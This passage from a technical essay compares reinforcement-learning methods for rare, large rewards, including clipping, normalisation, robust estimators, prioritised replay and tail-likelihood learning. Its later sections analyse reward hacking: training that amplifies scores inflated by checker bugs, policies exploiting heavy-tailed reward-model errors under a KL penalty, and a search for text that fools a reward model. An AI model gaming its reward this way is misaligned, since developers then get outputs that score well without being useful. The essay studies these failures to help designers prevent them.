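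In one test of Pop-Art, a network had to convert binary numbers to decimal. Most of the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth was 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a low learning rate, which avoided damage from the large number but made learning very slow in between. Pop-Art could use a learning rate ten times as high. Normalisation without Pop-Art's third step also learned faster than ordinary training, but each large number spoiled the predictions for the small ones. The network could tell from the input when the large number was coming, so the result shows that Pop-Art copes with differences in scale, but not whether it copes with large rewards that come without warning, such as a lottery win.

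In tests on 57 Atari games, replacing clipping with Pop-Art changed both behaviour and scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent had no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more. Scores also rose sharply in Centipede and Gopher, but fell in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that a discount factor of 0.99 made both agents too short-sighted to account for this long-run difference.

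Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 Atari games. The median difference in score was 0.4% and the mean was 34%, so a few games account for most of the gain. Clipped rewards happened to be a good proxy for what matters in many of these games, but designers can't count on that in other tasks.

### Normalisation in current practice

Many current methods divide by a measure of spread without Pop-Art's correction. *K-Score* (2026) says it is common to subtract a running mean and divide by a running standard deviation, but warns that this causes problems when the reward distribution changes as the agent learns. Policy-gradient programs often apply the same formula to each batch of advantages, which measure how much better an action did than expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this often helps in practice, but that it changes the exact direction of the gradient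 and that small batches give noisy statistics.

For rare rewards, the change in direction can be severe. Suppose each batch contains 50 plays of the lottery and 50 sure payments of 1. The table shows the lottery's average minus the sure payment's.

| Batch | Share of batches | Lead with raw rewards | Lead after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No win | 95% | −1 | −2 |
| One win | 5% | 19 | 0.19 |

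With raw rewards, the rare batches make up for the common ones and the lead averages zero. After normalisation, the lead averages about −1.9, so the agent learns to avoid the lottery. Even a prize of a million wouldn't help, because a win also increases the spread that the program divides by, so the lead in a batch with one win never exceeds about 0.2. GRPO can produce the same distortion within its groups of attempts when rewards vary greatly in size. Dividing by a spread averaged over many batches largely avoids this distortion.

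The agent in *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka et al., 2021) estimates each action's average advantage, divides it by a running measure of spread, and clips the result to between −1 and 1. The clipped advantages set a target for the policy, which can shift at most 46% of the probability from some actions to others. Because the agent clips after averaging, the lottery still has a positive advantage over a sure payment of 0.5 if the agent's estimates are right. Clipping each reward first would have reversed the order. In two Atari games, multiplying the advantages by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 hardly affected performance with clipping, but without it, performance fell quickly at factors of 100 or more.

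Recent comparisons give mixed support for normalisation. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied all rewards in Catch, a simple game, by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. It trained A2C, a policy-gradient method, with and without Pop-Art, using 12 random seeds per condition.

| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

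Pop-Art restored learning when rewards were too large but not when they were too small. The test multiplied every reward by the same factor, so it provides little evidence about rewards that are only occasionally large.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested reward normalisation and return normalisation on eight simulated control tasks in *Reward Inflation*. Neither beat unnormalised rewards overall. Reward normalisation did better on some tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, but much worse on an object-pushing task. Both were comparison methods for the paper's own proposal, which gradually increases all rewards during training, so more tuning might have improved their results. Still, the results suggest that normalisation isn't worth adding by default when rewards already have a reasonable scale.

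The same choice arises for language-model agents that receive an extra reward alongside the one for success. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards changes in the agent's beliefs, and this extra reward has no upper or lower limit. Without normalisation, or with a running average, large and often negative updates could outweigh the reward for success. Passing the extra reward through an S-shaped function removed too much information. Keeping only the positive changes worked best, but it could in principle let an agent gain reward by losing and regaining confidence, as with a crossing bonus.

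### Compressing values with a square root

*Observe and Look Further* (2018), by researchers at Google, replaced clipping with a function that compresses large values:

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

The constant ε is small, and the calculations here leave it out. A value of 100 becomes about 9 and a value of 10,000 becomes 99. The network learns compressed values, and the program expands them whenever it needs to add a reward:

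target = h(r + γh⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

The agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. It also learned from human demonstrations and used an extra training loss that allowed a longer planning horizon, so the result can't be attributed to the transform alone. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adopted the transform for another Atari agent because clipping had hidden the difference between high and low rewards.

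*Lucid Dreaming for Experience Replay* (2020) cites a proof that the transform reduces variance and still allows the agent to learn an optimal policy. The claim about optimality makes sense for a task without randomness, because h always gives a larger return a larger value, but it can't be true of every random task. The agent averages compressed outcomes, so it values the lottery at 0.03 and a sure payment of 0.5 at 0.22, although the lottery is worth twice as much. The prize would have to reach about 172,000 before the agent valued the lottery as highly as a sure payment of 1.

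The error is smaller in longer tasks. If the agent plays the lottery on every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the transformed estimate settles at about 29 after expansion. A square root curves less at high values, so a win distorts the average less when the agent expects substantial future reward. But the agent would still prefer a sure payment of 0.5 per step to the lottery.

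### Truncated averages and medians

Statisticians have developed averages that a few extreme samples can't ruin. Zhuang and Sui use two of them in place of the ordinary average. The truncated mean counts a sample as zero if its size is above a cut-off, and the cut-off rises as samples accumulate. When the variance is finite, the cut-off for the tth sample is

√(u·t / log(1/δ))

where δ is the permitted chance of error and u is an upper limit on the average squared reward, which is 1,000 for the lottery. With δ = 0.05, the cut-off passes 1,000 at about the 3,000th sample. The estimate therefore ignores any wins before then, about three on average, and counts all later wins in full. Its expected value is about 0.7 after 10,000 samples and 0.97 after 100,000.

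This method depends on knowing u. If u were set to 10 by mistake, wins would count as zero for the first 300,000 samples. An engineer who estimated u from a sample without any wins would set it even lower.

An agent could also stop playing the lottery before its wins begin to count. Zhuang and Sui's version of Q-learning prevents this with an exploration bonus. In one-step episodes, the bonus is still at least 8 when the cut-off reaches 1,000, so the agent has a strong reason to keep playing. Their neural-network version, Heavy-DQN, explores at random instead of using this bonus, and it needs a constant tuned for each task. It did better than ordinary DQN with heavy-tailed noise, but a valuable rare reward is a harder test, because symmetric noise averages out and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

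The other estimator, median-of-means, divides the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One extreme sample can affect only one block's average. With 100 lottery plays in each block, about 90% of blocks contain no win, so the median of ten blocks is 0 about 99.9% of the time. The next table gives the result for an unlimited number of blocks.

| Samples per block | Median of the block averages |
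|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 |
| 750 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

Adding blocks doesn't correct the estimate if each block is too small. A standard rule uses 30 blocks for 95% confidence, so the lottery needs about 21,000 samples before the estimate is more likely than not to rise above zero. An estimate of 0 after 3,000 samples is still well within the method's guarantee. The standard error of the ordinary average is then about 0.6, and the guarantee allows an error several times that size, so an estimate can meet the guarantee without reflecting the event at all.

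*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies median-of-means to offline learning, where an agent learns only from recorded runs. The method splits the runs into blocks, estimates Q-values from each block and takes the median for each state and action. Its value estimates were 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as those of ordinary methods when rewards were heavy-tailed. A related method for choosing policies, which also uses the variation between blocks to avoid actions whose value is uncertain, scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as the standard versions.

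The median can hide a rare disaster as easily as a rare prize. If one in 500 of the warehouse cart's trips through an aisle ends in a collision, a record of 6,000 trips would contain about 12 collisions. These would cost 12,000 euros, twice as much as the trips save. If an engineer splits the record into 30 blocks of 200 trips, about two-thirds of the blocks will contain no collision. The median block average is then a gain of one euro a trip, although the aisle loses one euro a trip overall. Using a low quantile of the block averages instead would include the collisions in the estimate, but would undervalue the lottery even more.

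### Dropping large gradients

Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, truncate the learning updates. They first show ordinary temporal-difference learning failing on a problem with 64 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and reward noise from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.4, which has infinite variance. The learner estimated values from four features of each state, kept its weights within a fixed distance of zero, averaged them over time and took small steps. Its average error still didn't shrink steadily and sometimes grew, because outliers caused huge errors in a noticeable fraction of runs. The truncated version converged with the same step size, distance limit and rewards.

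Their rule calculates the usual update, which is the temporal-difference error times the features of the current state. The learner skips any update larger than a limit b_t, which grows with the number of updates t. Ordinary gradient clipping instead shortens a large update to a limit that usually stays fixed. With b_t = t, for example, an agent that plays the lottery ignores wins for about the first 1,000 updates and then learns from them in full.

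Their theorem guarantees convergence under these assumptions:

- The rewards meet the earlier definition of heavy-tailed, with α = 1 + p, where p is above 0 and at most 1.
- The mean reward in every state is between −1 and 1.
- The agent follows a fixed policy and visits states in proportions that settle down quickly.
- Some weighted sum of the features gives the true values exactly, with weights inside the distance limit.

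The lottery meets the condition on mean rewards, but a rarely visited state that always gives a reward of 1,000 doesn't, unless the designer rescales the rewards. The theorem therefore applies more directly to large rewards that rarely occur by chance than to large rewards in rarely visited states.

Convergence can be slow. In general, the guaranteed squared error over T updates shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(p/(1+p)). Reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many updates when p = 1, and over 3,000 times as many in the 64-state example, where p is just under 0.4. If no feature is a combination of the others, these figures fall to roughly 10 and 320. The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that also improves its policy. Halving that agent's error takes about 64 times as much data when p = 1 and over 500 times as much when p is just under 0.4.

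### Learning the whole distribution

An agent can also learn the distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. A common method estimates a set of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the return that 90% of outcomes don't exceed. In the basic version, an outcome above the estimated quantile raises the estimate by 0.9 of a step, and an outcome below it lowers the estimate by 0.1. The estimate settles when outcomes fall below it nine times as often as above it. A win of 1,000 raises the estimate no more than a win of 1 does, if both are above it.

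This makes learning steady, but a limited set of quantiles can miss a rare reward. With 25 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at level 0.98, where the lottery still pays nothing, so all 25 quantiles and their average are zero. Capturing the prize takes more than 500 quantiles. With 501, the highest is 1,000 and the average is about 2, twice the correct value.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of learning to train robots with human help. The robot earns 10 for completing its task. It loses 1 for a safety violation, such as leaving the workspace, or for an action just before a person takes control. At each step the program considers several actions, averages each one's quantiles up to a chosen level and takes the action with the highest average.

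Suppose a risky action earns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while a careful one always earns 3.

| Highest quantile included | Risky action | Careful action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 3 |
| All | 4.5 | 3 |

Including more of the upper quantiles gives the success reward more influence. In simulation, a level of 0.9 slowed learning in a task where the robot picks up a cube. In a harder task, where the robot arranges boxes, it was the only level tested with a success rate below 80%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reward of 10, which outweighed the penalties of 1 and led the robot to choose unreliable actions. A level of 0.1 also slowed learning in the cube task. They chose 0.5 for the cube task and 0.7 for the box task.

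Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied the level, not the rewards. A level of 0.9 is also the closest to the ordinary average, which the agent is meant to maximise. If the robot does better when it leaves some outcomes out of that average, the penalties may be too small, or the agent's estimates of success may be too high early in training.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues found that a limit can be too strict. The program's loss function weights errors in proportion to their size up to a threshold and limits the effect of larger ones. They set the threshold at 10, equal to the success reward. Lowering it to 1, the usual value, cut success in the box task by 30.7%. The robot also had fewer safety violations, because it learned less from its successes and behaved more cautiously. Each result averages only three runs, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to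 chance alone.

### Choosing a method

A designer can run the lottery test using the event's frequency and size in the real task. The result often depends on whether the event is common enough to appear in most batches, blocks or quantiles.

| Method | What it bounds | Does it change the best policy? | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Each reward | Yes, if the sizes of rewards matter | When only the number of rewards matters |
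| Fixed limit on errors or gradients | Each update | It can, if large rewards are rare and random | To stop extreme updates, with a limit above the largest error that matters |
| Pop-Art | Each normalised target | No | When the scale of rewards is unknown or changes |
| Dividing by a batch's spread | The overall size of a batch's update | It can, if most batches miss the event | When rewards are similar in size or batches are large |
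| Clipping average advantages | Each change in the policy | No, if the estimates are accurate | When policy updates are too large |
| Square-root transform | The range of values that the network predicts | Not without randomness, but it can with it | When values vary widely and outcomes are fairly predictable |
| Truncation with a rising limit | Each sample or update, less strictly over time | Not in the long run, if the agent keeps exploring | When rewards are heavy-tailed and there is plenty of data |
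| Median-of-means | The influence of each block | It can, if most blocks miss the event | When extreme values are noise or blocks are large |
| Quantiles of returns | Each sample's effect on each quantile | It can, if there are too few quantiles or the agent uses only some of them | When the designer wants to control risk separately |

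## When should rare events be given extra weight on purpose?

Most methods in the last section limit the effect of a rare sample, and several end up ignoring the lottery altogether. A designer can instead show the agent the rare event more often than it happens. If the agent then corrects for the extra exposure, the event still gets the correct weight.

### Sampling more often and correcting for it

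In importance sampling, a simulator produces a rare event more often than it really occurs, and weights on the samples correct for the difference. If the event's true probability is ε and its probability in the simulator is ε̂, each sample with the event gets a weight of ε/ε̂, and each sample without it gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂).

If the simulator runs the lottery with a win probability of 0.5 instead of 0.001, a win counts as 1,000 × 0.001/0.5 = 2 and a loss as 0. The average is still 1, but the standard deviation falls from about 32 to 1. The agent can estimate the average to within 0.1 from 100 samples instead of 100,000.

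*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) builds this into temporal-difference learning. The method is for events that don't depend on the agent's current action, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. The designer has to know the event's true probability and be able to change it in the simulator, but needs no other knowledge of how the simulator works.

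1. At first, the simulator produces the rare event on half of all steps.
2. After each step, the agent multiplies the reward plus the discounted next estimate by the sample's weight, and compares the result with its old estimate.
3. The agent keeps running averages of how much the rare event and the ordinary steps each contribute to a state's value.
4. The program sets the simulated probability to the rare event's share of the total, within limits that keep it away from 0 and 1.

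Suppose ordinary steps give a reward of 1 and a rare step, with probability 0.001, gives 1,000. Both kinds of step contribute about 1 to the average reward, so the simulation should produce the rare step about half the time. Every weighted sample then equals about 2.0, the correct average, and a single sample would be enough. In real tasks, rewards vary among ordinary steps and among rare ones, so some noise remains.

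Frank and colleagues proved that their method's estimates converge to the same values as those of ordinary learning. In small random test problems, the ordinary learner had larger errors even though it took 2,300 steps for every step of their method. They then simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once every 1,460 days and undelivered traffic brought a large penalty. The program raised each link's failure rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the ordinary estimate fluctuated for much longer before reaching the same value.

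These experiments only estimated the value of a fixed policy and didn't try to improve it. The correction also requires knowing the true probability. If an engineer thinks the lottery pays out once in 500 steps when it really pays out once in 1,000, the estimate will be twice the correct value, however long the simulation runs.

The weights can also bring back the original problem. If the rare event is simulated with probability one half, each ordinary step has a weight of about 2, so the weights for ten ordinary steps in a row multiply to about 1,000. Such runs are rare but have a huge effect. Frank and colleagues avoid multiplying the weights by assuming that ordinary states and rare-event states have no features in common.

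Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argued in 2018 that a mind with few samples should over-sample extreme outcomes. Someone who judges a risk by imagining ten outcomes at their natural frequencies will leave out a one-in-1,000 disaster 99% of the time. If they imagine the disaster half the time, they will almost never leave it out, but they must then divide the weight of each imagined disaster by 500. Without that correction, a disaster with a loss of 1,000 would count as an average loss of 500 instead of 1.

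### Replaying surprising experiences

Many agents have no simulator with adjustable probabilities, but they can reuse their own experience. DQN, for example, keeps its last million steps in memory and learns from random samples of them, so it replays each step about eight times on average. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, changed the sampling so that surprising steps come up more often. The chance of replaying step i is

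P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

In one version, the priority pᵢ is the size of the step's last temporal-difference error plus a small constant. In the other, it is 1 divided by the step's rank in the memory by error size. The exponent α sets how strongly the priorities affect sampling, and α = 0 gives ordinary random replay.

The correction multiplies each update by

wᵢ = (1/(N·P(i)))^β

where N is the number of steps in memory. With β = 1, the correction cancels the extra sampling completely. Schaul and colleagues started at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised β to 1 by the end of training.

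Suppose a memory of 1,000 steps contains 999 with an error of 1 and one lottery win with an error of 1,000. With α = 0.6, the program replays the win about 59 times as often as random sampling would. At β = 0.4, the win has about 12 times its proper weight relative to the other steps, so early in training the agent learns from a distorted objective. As β approaches 1, this extra weight disappears, and the network makes many small adjustments for the win instead of a single large one, which should reduce the effect on its other estimates.

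Schaul and colleagues first tested prioritised replay on a task called the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent passes through a row of states, each with a right and a wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode, and only the last right action earns a reward. With ten states, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Random replay from a memory of 1,000 steps would select the one rewarded step only once per 1,000 updates, and the reward's value would still have to spread back to the earlier states. Prioritised replay needed far fewer updates, and the number needed differed between methods by several orders of magnitude.

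This test suits prioritised replay unusually well. The success is already in memory, so the agent doesn't have to find it, and the task has no randomness, so a large error always means there is something to learn. In the lottery, a win has an error of 999 even when the agent's estimate is exactly right, so the agent will keep replaying the win although it has nothing left to learn from it. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that errors are a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

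On 57 Atari games, prioritising by error size raised the median score from 111% to 128% of the human level, and learning was about twice as fast. Prioritising by rank raised it only to 113%. But these agents clipped rewards and errors, as the original DQN did, so the results are little evidence of how either method handles rare rewards that are much larger than the rest.

### Leaving out the correction

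Sometimes the designer wants the distortion. In another experiment, Schaul and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after removing 99% of the training examples of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The test set still contained all ten digits in their usual proportions. A network trained with uncorrected prioritised sampling did almost as well as one that gave each remaining example of the rare digits 100 times the usual weight. Correcting fully for the extra sampling would have restored the training set's frequencies, which did not match the test set's.

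Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, used uncorrected replay to make an agent more cautious. Their program replays actions with variable rewards more often, and for the most variable actions it picks the worst outcomes so far. They proved that Q-learning still converges if the replay probabilities do, but to the values of a task with altered rewards and transitions. In two grid worlds, their method learned a safe policy.

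If half of the warehouse cart's updates come from replay and 0.4% of the replays are collisions, the cart learns as if about one trip in 500 through the short aisle ended in a collision, instead of one in 10,000. This has nearly the same effect as raising the collision penalty from 1,000 to 20,000, which would make the cart avoid the aisle.

A designer who wants that much caution could write it into the reward function, where other people can see it. With biased replay, the amount of caution depends on sampling settings that few people would think to check. The cart also can't learn from replay about collisions it hasn't had yet.

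### Rewards that fade as events become common

Justesen and Risi (2018), in *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events*, based the reward itself on rarity. The designer lists events such as moving, picking up an item or killing an enemy, and each occurrence of an event earns

1 / max(μ, 0.01)

where μ is the average number of times the event happened per episode over the last 100 episodes. An event that happened once in those 100 episodes earns 100. If it happens in half of all episodes, it earns 2, and if it happens 80 times per episode, it earns about 0.01.

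An event that happens as often as usual therefore adds 1 to the episode's total reward, whether the event is common or rare. The agent can earn more by producing the event more often than usual, but only until the average catches up, so repeating one event becomes less and less worthwhile.

Justesen and Risi tested the rule with 26 kinds of event in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. One agent learned only from the rarity rewards, and the other only from the game's own rewards. The table shows the agents' average game scores.

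| Scenario | Trained on the game's rewards | Trained on rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving in an open room | 399 | 1,261 |
| Surviving in a maze | 305 | 1,427 |
| Reaching armour past enemies | 0 | 40 |
| Finding armour in a maze | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Fighting in an arena | 4,611 | 4,062 |

In the arena, the agent trained on the game's rewards always went for the plasma gun, the strongest weapon. The other agent learned to use every weapon, and it scored higher in four of the five arena variants that had only one kind of weapon.

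Justesen and Risi trained each method only once per scenario. Their significance tests compare 100 games played by each trained agent, so they show that one agent was better than the other, but not that the method would do better again with another random seed. The rarity agent also had some help from the game's rewards, because the program kept the version with the highest game score.

That selection mattered in the scenario where the agent had to find armour in a maze, and picking it up ended the episode. Once the agent did this in every episode, the armour earned a reward of only 1, and late in training the agent began to avoid it so that it could keep moving around the maze. Justesen and Risi expected the agent to return to the armour as pickups became rare again, and suggested that it might alternate between the two behaviours.

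Rarity rewards are therefore better for exploring a task than for defining what success is worth. The list of rewarded events must also exclude anything harmful. A self-driving car that earned rarity rewards for collisions would receive the full reward of 100 for its first crash, and the reward for crashing would rise again each time the car learned to drive safely.

### Giving rare successes a larger share

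*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces *MaxRL*, which gives extra weight only to events that the original reward already counts as good. The method is for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success probability p over all problems, while MaxRL aims to maximise the average of log p.

The logarithm makes the same improvement count for more on a hard problem. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 increases log p by 0.011, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 increases log p by 0.69. *RL2ML* (2026) expresses this difference as a weight on each problem's gradient, which is 1 in ordinary learning and 1/p under the logarithm.

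For a single problem, the policy with the highest p also has the highest log p, but maximizing the two can lead to different policies when doing better on one problem means doing worse on another. Suppose one policy solves an easy problem every time and a hard one 1% of the time, while another solves each 40% of the time. Ordinary learning would select the first because its average p is higher, while maximizing average log p would select the second.

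Because p is unknown, the program samples several attempts at each problem and divides by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts.

| Successes among 16 attempts | Weight of each success, ordinary learning | Weight of each success, MaxRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 15 | 1/16 | 1/15 |

When only one of 16 attempts succeeds, that success therefore counts 16 times as much as in ordinary learning, but when 15 succeed, each counts almost the same as in ordinary learning. With 16 attempts, a success can't count more than 16 times as much, however rare success is. Sampling more attempts raises this limit and brings the training objective closer to log p, whereas in ordinary learning it only reduces noise.

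Tail-likelihood learning, the method that Ramasubramanian and colleagues released in September 2026, extends this to graded rewards. It maximises

∫₀¹ log P(r > τ) dτ

At each cut-off, the attempts that exceed it share one unit of credit equally. An attempt's weight is its total credit from all the cut-offs below its reward. For a group of four attempts, the weights are:

| Reward | Ordinary weight | Tail-likelihood weight |
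|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The best attempt gets 0.40 of its 0.58 weight from cut-offs that no other attempt reached. In practice, the program then subtracts the group's average weight to reduce noise.

This objective can rank a policy above one with a higher average reward. With groups of 16 attempts, it ranks the erratic policy from the first section, which averaged 0.48, above the steady one, which always earned 0.55. This ranking makes sense if someone can generate several attempts and keep the best, because the better of two attempts by the erratic policy averages 0.64. The ranking would be wrong for a robot that gets only one attempt.

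### Results on mazes and code

The largest gains came where good attempts were rare at the start. In Ramasubramanian and colleagues' mazes, tail-likelihood learning worked even with the weakest starting models, where GRPO and RLOO had failed. These models found a shortest path in only 0.01% of attempts, so about one in 625 groups of 16 attempts contained one. Partial credit probably helped, because the method gives extra weight to the best attempt in each group even if it doesn't reach the exit.

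In the code experiment, tail-likelihood learning was the method that reached an average reward of 2.92 instead of converging on copies. It kept generating risky rewrites, so fewer of its programs were correct.

Tail-likelihood learning had a larger lead over GRPO and RLOO when the researchers generated 1,024 programs for each problem in a separate test set and kept the best one. The average speed-up was 7.7 times with tail-likelihood learning, 0.98 times with GRPO and 0.96 times with RLOO. All methods had the same amount of training, and tail-likelihood learning was still improving when training ended.

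In the task of clicking items on a screen, tail-likelihood learning and RLOO did about equally well with one attempt. With repeated attempts, the smaller of two models trained with tail-likelihood learning needed 8 attempts to match the success rate that RLOO reached with 1,024, but someone has to recognise which of the 8 clicks is right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that MaxRL makes repeated sampling up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO does on mathematics problems, provided a perfect verifier picks out the correct answers.

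### When the highest score is a mistake

Giving extra weight to rare high scores also gives it to scores that are high by mistake. Suppose 15 of 16 programs correctly earn 0.5, and one earns 1.0 because of a bug in the scoring. In ordinary learning, the false score counts twice as much as a correct one. In tail-likelihood learning, it counts 17 times as much, more than the 15 correct scores combined.

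Hard problems are especially vulnerable to checker errors. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in 1,000. If the model solves a problem half the time, only about 0.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves a problem 0.01% of the time, 91% are wrong. MaxRL gives these hard problems the most weight. The danger hardly arises with mazes, because a program can check a path exactly. It is more serious for code, because a fast program may pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. The simulated timing in Ramasubramanian and colleagues' experiment wouldn't catch such a program.

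The problem is harder when the reward is itself learned. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a reply. To limit the damage from its errors, they penalise the language model for moving away from the model it started as. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the trained model's outputs, where P and Q are an output's probabilities under the trained model and the starting model. It is zero when both models give every output the same probability.

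Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty is enough. They write the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness isn't, they prove that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential, which is a broader definition than the one used so far.

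The proof uses a policy that makes a few outputs with enormous errors slightly more common. A policy can add at least 10 to the average reward by producing rewards above 100 in 10% of its outputs, or rewards above a million in 0.001% of them. The table shows the KL divergence for two starting models. The chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ in the first model, which is heavy-tailed, and e⁻ˣ in the second, which is light-tailed.

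| Rewards above | Share of outputs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, enormous rewards are common enough in the starting model that the policy hardly has to change to reach the same average. In the last row, the policy behaves as before in 99,999 of 100,000 outputs, so it is hardly any more useful. With a light tail, a policy that stays close to the starting model can gain only a little reward.

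But light tails don't guarantee a useful policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that usefulness can grow without limit as the penalty weakens, but only if usefulness has no upper limit and the error is independent of it. They say this independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. In one of their examples, the reward is correct on average at every level of usefulness, but only moderately useful outputs have errors. The highest scores then come almost entirely from moderately useful outputs with errors that raise their scores.

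They also tested two open reward models, a small one and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and Starling also scored 16,000 chatbot replies. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text that would fool Starling found a sequence scoring 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A chatbot that used this sequence in 1% of its replies would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

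This is reassuring about those two models, but not about reward models in general. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it, and the search covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts. A sample of 16,000 replies would miss an error that affects one reply in 100,000 about 85% of the time, yet a model that generates millions of replies during training would trigger it many times.

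### Verification sets the limit

Extra weight can be harmful even when errors aren't heavy-tailed. Suppose the usefulness of outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one output in 1,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake. The table shows the average usefulness of the outputs that score above a given cut-off, with and without a check that catches 99% of the mistakes.

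| Scores above | Average usefulness, no check | Average usefulness, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Raising the score cutoff for selection helps at first, while correct high scores still outnumber mistaken ones. At higher cutoffs, nearly all the high scores are mistakes, and the selected outputs are no better than average. Checking the scores raises the cutoff at which this happens but doesn't prevent it. Extra weight for high scores is therefore safe only up to the level at which someone can verify them, and only if the check makes mistakes much less often than real successes occur.

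Limiting the reward to a fixed range only partly solves the problem. It prevents the unlimited rewards in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but the bug in the code example caused harm even with rewards between 0 and 1. A limit can also remove an incentive the designer needs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped.

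A designer who can verify scores only up to a certain level could cap the reward at that level. If nobody has checked any program that scored above 0.5, a cap of 0.5 gives all 16 programs in the earlier example the same weight, including the one with the false score. A real breakthrough would also get no extra weight until someone checked it and raised the cap.
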